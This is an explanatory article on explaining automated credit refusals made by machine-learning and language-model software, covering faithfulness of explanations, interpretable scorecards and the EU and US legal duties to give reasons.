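# Explainable AI and language-model transparency in self-learning business software

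## What it means to explain a business algorithm

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because machine-learning software, which learns from data, can be accurate even when nobody, including its makers, can say why it gave a particular answer. Businesses use such software to score customers, screen job applicants and detect fraud. They increasingly also use large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, to draft letters and act on records. When the output is a refusal, someone will want to know why, and in some cases the law entitles them to an explanation.

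In an invented example, a retailer lets customers pay in instalments, and its software estimates the probability that an applicant will default. The software bases this estimate on the number of missed payments on record (M), the share of available credit the applicant already uses (credit utilisation, U), and the number of months the applicant has been a customer (T). It declines the application if the estimated probability is 0.18 or more. A language model then drafts the letter telling the applicant the decision.

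| | M | U | T | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2 | 80% | 4 | 0.32 | Declined |
| Reference customer | 0 | 30% | 36 | 0.08 | Accepted |

The second row describes the reference customer, who serves as the reference case, meaning the input against which an explanation measures each contribution. The question "why is the predicted risk 0.32?" has no definite answer without a reference case to compare it with. Here, the question is why this applicant's predicted risk is 0.24 higher than the reference customer's.

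### Programmed rules and learned models

A programmer could have written the refusal as a rule that declines anyone with two or more missed payments who has been a customer for less than a year. The rule itself would explain the refusal, and the retailer could ask whoever chose those thresholds why they chose them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the legal definition of AI software that only executes rules written by people. One of their examples of a system that learns is a spam filter. Its developers supply emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and training finds patterns that distinguish the two groups and also apply to new emails.

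For the instalment plan, the labelled examples would be past customers, each marked as having repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit those outcomes reasonably well, without anyone setting a rule that two missed payments are too many.

That alone doesn't make a model unreadable. Logistic regression, an old statistical method, has one learned number for each input:

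$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 U + b_3 T)}}$$

Anyone can see from a positive $b_1$ that missed payments raise the predicted risk. In larger models, individual numbers no longer have such clear meanings. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of connections, each with a numerical weight, and training starts from random weights and adjusts them all in small steps. In the finished network, no single weight stands for "missed payments count against the applicant". The effect of a missed payment is spread over many weights and depends on the other inputs, so a second one might matter a great deal for a four-month customer and hardly at all for a ten-year one. Large language models have billions of weights, and a person can print them all and check the arithmetic without finding a reason to put in a letter to the applicant.

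### Four ways the software changes after release

The European Commission's guidelines use "adaptiveness" to mean self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while it is in use, so that the same inputs may give different results. A system can count as AI under the EU's AI Act without being adaptive. Businesses tend to use "it learns" more broadly. In this wider sense, a self-learning system is any software whose behaviour comes from data and changes after release. This happens in four ways, which call for different precautions.

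Scheduled retraining is the most familiar form of self-learning. Microsoft's sales software scores leads (potential customers) and by default retrains its scoring model every 15 days on the latest records. It publishes the new version automatically if the new version's accuracy is at least 95% of the active model's, or if the active model is more than three months old. A model with 76% accuracy can therefore replace one with 80%, and once the active model is more than three months old, the published conditions set no minimum accuracy for its replacement. Under a similar schedule, the declined applicant might score 0.32 in March and 0.17 in April for the same application. If the retailer computed an explanation in April from the new model, it would be explaining an acceptance, although the applicant was refused.

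Continuous updating shortens the cycle to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor does this with Composer, a language model that writes code. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's interactions with the released version, converts users' reactions into a reward signal, uses that signal to adjust all the model's weights, then tests and releases the updated model. Each cycle takes about five hours.

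Most language models in business use do not learn from their conversations, if learning means a change in the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in an AI news publication, explains that telling a model it did well in a chat does not change its weights. When a chatbot recalls last week's conversation, the software has usually fetched text from a separate database and given it to the model along with the new question. Retrieval-augmented generation does the same with documents. If a retailer keeps its lending policy in such a database and someone edits the policy, the letters the model writes tomorrow may differ from today's even though the model is identical. Explaining the difference requires looking at what the model received.

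Fan, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a language model is normally "trained once, frozen and deployed", and that the effect of a prompt ends with the task. Their experiment was an exception. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and the tools to edit and test them, and its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Of the smaller models in the same family, one made no edit, and the other two tried edits that left them unable to solve the problems. The experiment required dedicated sessions with permission to write to the weights, which a retailer's customer does not have when typing into a chat window.

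The remaining kind of change is an update by the model's supplier, which may involve no action by the retailer. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the model name "chat-latest" at a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Software that calls the model by that name gets the new version automatically, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A fixed name is safer but does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a fault that had degraded image understanding in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT more conversational by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation.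 Customers cannot always stay with an old version, because OpenAI regularly retires older models, as its *Deprecations* page warns.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

The distinctions between the main concepts matter more than their labels, which writers on these systems use inconsistently. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms and others do not.

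Transparency means disclosing that a company uses a system, what data went into it, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails. A retailer could publish all of this and a rejected applicant would still not know why their application failed.

Interpretability is a property of the model. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, as with the logistic regression above or a small decision tree. A person cannot follow how an opaque model gets from input to output by reading it, so the best available option is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the fact. Atakishiyev and colleagues' survey classifies language models as black boxes.

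*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards agency NIST, broadly defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. In its loan example, the output is the approval or denial. The process includes the design, the workflow and the documentation of the data, so an explanation of the process is close to what transparency provides.

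An explanation can also be local, covering a single output, or global, describing how the model behaves across all its inputs. In Microsoft's example of a local explanation, lead A scores 80 and lead B scores 50, and the salesperson can open a list of the factors that most influenced B's low score. In a logistic regression, the same coefficients provide both kinds of explanation. With an opaque model, the local explanation can't be inferred from the global one, because a model that relies mostly on missed payments across the whole customer base may still have declined a particular applicant mainly for 80% credit utilisation. Input shares, which methods such as SHAP compute, and counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have reversed the outcome, are typically local.

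### Convincing explanations and true ones

Now suppose the retailer gives the drafting model only the application form and the word "declined". The drafting model has no access to the model that computed the score. It will still write a fluent letter, quite possibly one that gives the two missed payments as the reason, because refusal letters often cite missed payments. If utilisation did most to raise the score, that reason is wrong, and an applicant who believes the letter will worry about the payment record when paying down a card balance would have helped more.

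Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard vocabulary for describing explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be one without the other. One of their examples resembles the retailer's letter. In it, a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, explains another model's decision. The generator learns to sound like a person explaining, but nothing ensures that its explanations are faithful. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences, as when a judge relies on a model's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. That seems right for credit as well, since a customer who receives a baffling letter will at least call to ask about it.

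When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached that answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the imbalance partly to developers, whose training methods favour plausible explanations, and partly to researchers, who mostly evaluate these explanations for plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still counts faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies. Because these proxies rest on different assumptions, their results can vary between tasks and models.

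### NIST's four principles

Phillips and colleagues' four principles are a compact statement of what an explainable system should achieve:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand them.
3. Explanation accuracy: the reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident.

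The retailer's letter meets the first principle by giving a reason, since that principle sets no standard for the reason's quality. It meets the second if it puts the data field "U = 0.80" into words as "you are using 80% of the credit available to you". The third is the same as faithfulness, and the letter fails it. The fourth, which is easy to overlook, concerns cases the model has little basis to judge. If the training data contained hardly anyone with less than six months' history, a four-month customer's case should go to a person, but an ordinary scoring model returns a number for any input.

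Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If the retailer's risk estimates are well calibrated, about 32 of every 100 applicants who score 0.32 would default and about 68 would repay. The software declines all 100. Even if it explained every refusal accurately, it would still have rejected about 68 applicants who would have repaid.

The second and third principles also conflict. A full account of the computation may be accurate but useless to the applicant, while a sentence the applicant understands at once leaves out most of the computation. Phillips and colleagues accept this and allow the appropriate level of detail to vary with the audience, so the principles are better suited to stating an aim than to certifying that a system has met it.

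### Five people, one refusal

How much detail is right depends on what the person wants to find out. The declined application raises at least these questions:

- The applicant: Why did you turn me down? Is the information you used correct? What would I have to change to be accepted?
- The clerk who handles the complaint: Should I trust this score or override it? Is there something about this person that the three inputs miss?
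- The developer: Is the model picking up real risk, or an accident of the data? If the retailer moved old accounts to a new system last spring and the move reset their start dates, some customers with T = 4 have been there for years.
- The auditor: Which version of the model scored this application, on what data, and would it give 0.32 again? Does it treat comparable applicants alike? Did the letter state the reasons that actually moved the score?
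- The buyer, meaning the manager at the retailer who chose the software: What did the supplier train and test it on, are our customers like those people, and will anyone tell us before the model changes?

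## Working out who is owed an explanation, and of what

The applicant has the strongest legal claim to an answer of anyone who might question the declined application. A regulator can demand records, and the clerk and the buyer can rely on the information suppliers must give their business customers. The developer depends on whatever the retailer chooses to pay for. The retailer should decide what it owes each of them before it picks an explanation technique, because a method that satisfies one duty may not help with another.

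A workable order is:

1. Name the decision. A single application produces a risk score, a refusal and a letter, and different rules can attach to each.
2. Name the person affected and note where they live (in the United States, which state).
3. Establish how the decision comes about. The software may refuse on its own, a clerk may decide after seeing the score, or another company may have supplied the score.
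4. Find the laws that these facts trigger, and the date from which each applies.
5. Write down what the explanation must contain, who receives it, whether that person has to ask for it, and the deadline.

The purpose of the software matters as much as its technology. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and filtering job applications. The credit entry expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, so the retailer could run a credit score and a fraud check on the same customer records and face the high-risk rules only for the credit score.

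### Disclosing, documenting and giving reasons

A duty to disclose requires a company to tell people that AI is in use. The company can meet this duty by labelling a chatbot as software, without explaining anything. A duty to document requires the company to describe the whole system's purpose, data, accuracy and limits in writing for business customers, auditors or authorities. A duty to give reasons requires it to explain an individual decision about a particular person.

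Companies can easily mistake compliance with one transparency duty for compliance with all of them. A lender can label its chatbot and keep detailed documentation on its scoring model without giving applicants reasons for its decisions. It can also send every rejected applicant accurate reasons without disclosing that a machine-learning model produced the decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

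In the EU, the duty to give reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

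Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the information they need to contest a decision. On request, the company must confirm that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require similar information when the company collects data from the person or obtains it from elsewhere. This earlier notice describes the process in general because there is no decision to explain yet.

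In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a German credit agency's scoring in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that an automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Before the ruling, the word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to leave a loophole. A credit agency could argue that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision, and the lender could reply that a member of its staff had looked at the number.

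The retailer's own software declines everyone who scores 0.18 or above, and no person is involved, so Article 22 applies even without *SCHUFA*. The judgment would matter if the retailer bought its scores from an agency and had clerks confirm the refusals. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". Presumably, the more often records show clerks departing from the score, the stronger the argument that people make the decisions. Much the same question arises if the retailer has a clerk review its own score, because under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, token human involvement does not avoid Article 22.

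### The refused phone contract

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) clarified what "meaningful information" means in practice. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, but Austria's Federal Administrative Court found against it in October 2019. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at the prediction about her. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further. The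 City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it thought the company had already done enough. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

That court appointed an expert to say what a sufficient answer would include. The expert said it needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the formula had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

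The Vienna court also wanted a check because the company's account looked false. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator acted on an assessment that she could not be relied on for €10 a month. In explainable AI terms, the explanation was unfaithful, and a rejected customer had no way of finding out why.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached in their case. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the result it gave her, it had to explain the procedure that led to the real one.

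The words "actually applied" rule out a letter in which the retailer's language model guesses at the reason. Even if the letter were concise and readable, it would describe a procedure that nobody had applied.

At the other extreme, the CJEU held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is an explanation. This is because CK needed the explanation to put her side and contest the refusal, and a page of coefficients would not have helped her do that. Much of the expert's list is therefore not a model answer, since the formula would not have been sufficient and the guidelines the Court cites do not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm.

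The Court did suggest that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The declined applicant might be told whether the outcome would have been different with credit utilisation of 30% instead of 80% and everything else unchanged. Lawyers and engineers sometimes read this passage as endorsing counterfactual explanations, which it does only cautiously. The Court wrote that the national court "could" accept such information, but didn't say that companies must provide it or that it will always be enough. The wording also doesn't settle whether the company should report the smallest change that reverses the outcome or the effect of several changes the person might ask about.

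The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a slightly broader requirement, that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them. The press release is not binding, but this seems the safer standard to design for. An applicant who is told only "we used your payment record, your credit utilisation and your time as a customer" can contest only the accuracy of those data.

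### What happens to trade secrets

A company may not decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, the CJEU requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of it the person may see.

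An Austrian statute generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because a member state cannot decide in advance the result of weighing access against secrecy. That weighing also cannot end in a complete refusal to provide information.

The same procedure covers the expert's proposed list of comparison scores, to the extent that it contains other customers' personal data. An authority or court would look at that data before CK could receive it. Applicants therefore have a right to a true explanation but limited means of checking for themselves that it is true, so in a disputed case much depends on whether someone with legal powers examines the calculation.

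The retailer can separate the material beforehand into a plain account of the data and their effect, which it can send to the applicant, and a file of coefficients that it could hand to an authority. If a supplier owns the model, the retailer needs a contract that lets it obtain both.

### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a retailer that builds and uses its own scoring software is both provider and deployer.

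The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved several of the dates. The ones that matter for explanations are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on telling people about AI; also the Act's general starting date |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content under Article 50(2), for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
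| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate |

Article 50 sets out disclosure duties. The law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that these apply to products that talk to users or generate text, images, audio or video, whether or not the system is high-risk. Another firm, COBALT, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the European Commission has published guidelines on the article and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

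Article 50 does not oblige the retailer, as a deployer, to tell the applicant that a language model wrote the refusal letter or why the application failed. A deployer's duty to label generated text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the refusal letter is private. The provider of the model that drafts the letters must, with some exceptions, mark the model's output in a form that machines can detect. If a chatbot answers customers' questions, its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

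Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it and, where applicable, the system's technical capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" mean that Article 13 does not require every high-risk system to produce explanations. The clerk and the buyer benefit from the article directly, but the applicant benefits only if the retailer uses what it has learned.

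Under Article 26, the retailer, as deployer, will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. If an Annex III system makes decisions about people or helps to make them, the deployer must also tell those people that it is using such a system on them, but this duty also doesn't require it to give reasons.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was in service before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A retailer that introduced its credit score in 2025 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore still be outside Articles 13 and 26 in 2028, although it is harder to judge whether the design has changed significantly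 when the software retrains itself.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act sets out its own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a critical infrastructure system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

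Article 86 has no equivalent of the GDPR's "solely". If a clerk had weighed the risk score against the applicant's payslips and then refused, the decision might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would still be a decision on the basis of the system's output. Article 86 fills this gap. It applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it adds little when software refuses people automatically.

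Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act and applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because none of the exceptions in the amended Article 113 mentions it. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which the amended Article 113 postpones along with Sections 2 and 3.

Article 86 is formally in force, but it seems to give a declined credit applicant nothing to rely on before 2 December 2027, and perhaps nothing even then if the software is old. Annex III lists the systems referred to in Article 6(2), and Article 6(3) removes some of them, so nobody can apply the list properly until Article 6 is in force. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports this reading, because it exempts operators of existing high-risk systems from the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter, unless the systems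 are later significantly redesigned. This is an inference from the text, which a court could reject. An applicant could argue that Annex III names credit scoring in plain words and that nothing more is needed.

In consumer credit, another law should close much of the gap sooner. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) requires national rules that apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer may request human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision. This right applies even when the processing is only part of the assessment, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. The directive would cover the retailer's plan if it spread the price over twelve monthly payments, although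 some short interest-free deferrals that shops offer themselves are exempt. A retailer that designs its letter to meet the GDPR and the directive will already meet most of what Article 86 could require.

### Principal reasons in the United States

US federal law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its rules for refused credit are older and more specific than the EU's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to send an adverse action notice when it refuses credit. The creditor must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also either give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days.

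An instalment plan is credit for this purpose, because the buyer defers payment. Regulation B exempts "incidental credit" from the notice rules. This is credit that has no finance charge, does not come from a credit card account and is payable in no more than four instalments. An interest-free plan with four payments may therefore need no notice, but the twelve-payment plan does.

The reasons must be specific and must indicate the principal reasons for the refusal. A creditor cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official interpretations that accompany Regulation B add detail that matters for machine-learning models:

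- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The creditor must disclose an actual reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The example is the age of a car.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is sufficient, without saying that the period was too short.

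Because of the last point, the American notice explains less than the CJEU requires. A notice reading "credit utilisation; missed payments" could be valid under Regulation B, but the applicant would not learn from it how the software used either fact or whether paying down a card would have changed the outcome.

The interpretations are more exact than EU law about the reference case. For a scoring system, the creditor may select as principal reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable. The retailer's reference customer, who passes comfortably, represents neither group. Suppose people who narrowly pass typically use 75% of their available credit. The applicant's 80% is unremarkable compared with that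 figure, but looks like a major reason for the refusal compared with the reference customer's 30%. The retailer could therefore send the wrong reasons even if it calculated the comparison with its reference customer correctly.

If the retailer took the missed payments or the utilisation figure from a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the bureau and to tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

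### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the bureau stated in Circular 2022-03 that creditors using complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any part of a credit decision must still give applicants the specific reasons, however hard the model is to interpret. In Circular 2023-03, the bureau warned creditors against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form if that was not the real one.

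Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew a large body of guidance on 12 May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes both circulars with that date. Articles and compliance manuals that cite them as current are out of date.

The withdrawal left creditors' duties in place, because the circulars only interpreted them. Congress has not repealed the requirement to state reasons, and Regulation B contains no exception for models that are difficult to explain. The bureau's warning about the sample forms also appears in substance in the regulation's appendix, which states that a creditor does not comply by checking the closest listed factor when it used a different one. Creditors no longer have the bureau's account of how it would apply those provisions to machine learning, and they may reasonably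 expect less federal pressure on the point. Private claims remain possible, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in consumer lawsuits (NCLC, 2025).

### State rules and bank guidance

California and Colorado have moved closer to the European approach. In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions, including lending. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to provide a notice before use, a way to opt out in many cases and, on request, information about the logic and the outcome. However, the underlying privacy statute exempts personal data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, already governs. For a retailer that offers credit, the exemption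 may cover much of its scoring data but not its recruitment software.

Colorado's 2024 AI law went further on reasons. As written, it would give people who received an adverse decision the right to learn the principal reasons, how much the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data it processed. They would also have a chance to correct the data and appeal. The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers have debated replacing it. The 2024 text shows what a state can require, but a lender in Colorado would need to check the current statute.

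Banks also have guidance from 2011, in which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, asked them to validate their models independently, monitor them in use, and document them well enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its limits are. The guidance gives a rejected customer no rights, and it would affect the retailer only indirectly, for instance if a partner bank made the loans and insisted on seeing the retailer's validation records. A bank should confirm which version its regulator currently applies.

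### Requirements for the declined application

The retailer can now fill in its table. It assumes a twelve-payment plan, automatic refusal and a decision made in October 2026.

| | EU | US (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the duty | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B |
| Must the applicant ask? | Not for the up-front notice; yes for the explanation under Article 15 | No; the retailer must send a notice, though it may offer the reasons on request |
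| Deadline | Normally one month from the request | 30 days from the completed application |
| Content | The data used (M = 2, U = 80%, T = 4), how the software used them and, preferably, which changes would have altered the result | The principal reasons, specific and true of the model |
| Not sufficient | The formula alone; a refusal that cites trade secrets | "Your score was too low"; the nearest reason on a sample form |
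| What the applicant can do next | Obtain human intervention, give their view, contest the decision | Dispute errors in a credit report, if the retailer used one |
| Disclosure that software decided | Yes, under the GDPR; a further AI Act duty from December 2027 for systems it covers | None under Regulation B |
| Records of the system | AI Act duties from December 2027, unless the system is older and its design stays the same | No general duty to document the model; application records kept for 25 months |

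The two "Content" cells require different calculations. In the US, the retailer must rank the inputs by how much each counted against the applicant. It could list all three inputs without exceeding the suggested maximum of four, but the notice would be wrong if one of them had barely affected the score or had helped the applicant. In the EU, an applicant given only a ranking would not know what to contest, so the retailer also needs to rerun the version of the model that made the decision, this time with changed data.

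## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

Both calculations are straightforward if a person can follow the model itself, so the retailer should decide before training whether it needs an opaque model. An interpretable model may be somewhat less accurate. With an opaque one, the retailer has to rely on post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME (covered in the next section), which can give wrong reasons for the model's output.

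### How readable models produce a score

A scorecard is the traditional choice in lending. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, describe such scores as models that a person can compute by adding up points from a table. The retailer's scorecard might look like this, with more points meaning more risk:

| Input | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
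| Missed payments (M) | None: 0 | One: 3 | Two or more: 5 |
| Credit utilisation (U) | Under 50%: 0 | 50% to under 75%: 4 | 75% or more: 9 |
| Months as a customer (T) | 24 or more: 0 | 6 to 23: 1 | Under 6: 3 |

A formula converts the points into the predicted risk, p:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.44 + 0.1 \times \text{points}$$

The applicant gets 5 + 9 + 3 = 17 points, which gives a risk of 0.32. The reference customer gets 0 points, for a risk of 0.08. The software declines anyone with 10 points or more, because 10 is the lowest total with a risk above 0.18.

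A clerk can read from the table the reasons for the result and what would have changed it. With utilisation under 50%, the applicant would have had 8 points and a risk of 0.16, low enough to be accepted. A clean payment record would have left 12 points, and two years as a customer would have left 14, so neither change alone would have been enough.

The scorecard is crude in places. Someone at 75% utilisation gets five more points than someone at 74%. High utilisation also counts the same whatever else is on the record. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of two borrowers at 85% utilisation, one with a fifteen-year record and no late payments, the other with a two-year record and recent late payments. A conventional scorecard gives their utilisation the same value.

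A decision tree can treat those two cases differently. The retailer's tree might first split customers at 75% utilisation, then split the high group by whether they have missed a payment and the low group by whether they have been customers for a year. The tree records the share of past customers who defaulted in each of the four resulting groups. The applicant falls in the group with high utilisation and missed payments, where 32 in 100 defaulted, and the path to that group explains the prediction.

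A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the scorecard's bands with curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_M(M) + f_U(U) + f_T(T)$$

Each function $f$ converts one input into a contribution, and anyone can plot it. In logistic regression every $f$ is a straight line, and in a scorecard it is a step function. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns the shape of each $f$ from data. As Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) explain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, training uses one input to fit a small tree to the remaining errors, updates the errors and moves to the next input, for up to ten thousand rounds. The trees for each input add up to a single curve. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as $f_{MU}(M, U)$, so that a missed payment counts for more when utilisation is high.

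XGBoost and LightGBM, the usual opaque models for tables of data, also add up the outputs of many trees. But each tree can combine several inputs, so the total doesn't separate into one curve per input.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known opponent of explaining opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten.

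An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs using inputs that the model itself does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

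This argument works against explanations that are substitute models, but it is weaker against a statement that someone has checked by rerunning the opaque model. If the risk falls to 0.16 when the retailer changes utilisation to 30%, it is true that the change would have reversed the refusal. Rudin replies that such statements are not enough for serious decisions, partly because they don't help a person combine the score with information the model never had.

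She also calls it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. She finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on well-prepared structured data, such as tables whose columns have a natural meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

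Her most striking example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that is about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the example doesn't show that three rules could match a model learned from data, such as XGBoost.

### What the accuracy comparisons show

Most comparisons use the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

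In 2018, FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released records of applicants for home-equity credit and challenged researchers to explain opaque models trained on them. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. Researchers still use the data. Georgantas and Richiardi, for example, tested their points scores on it.

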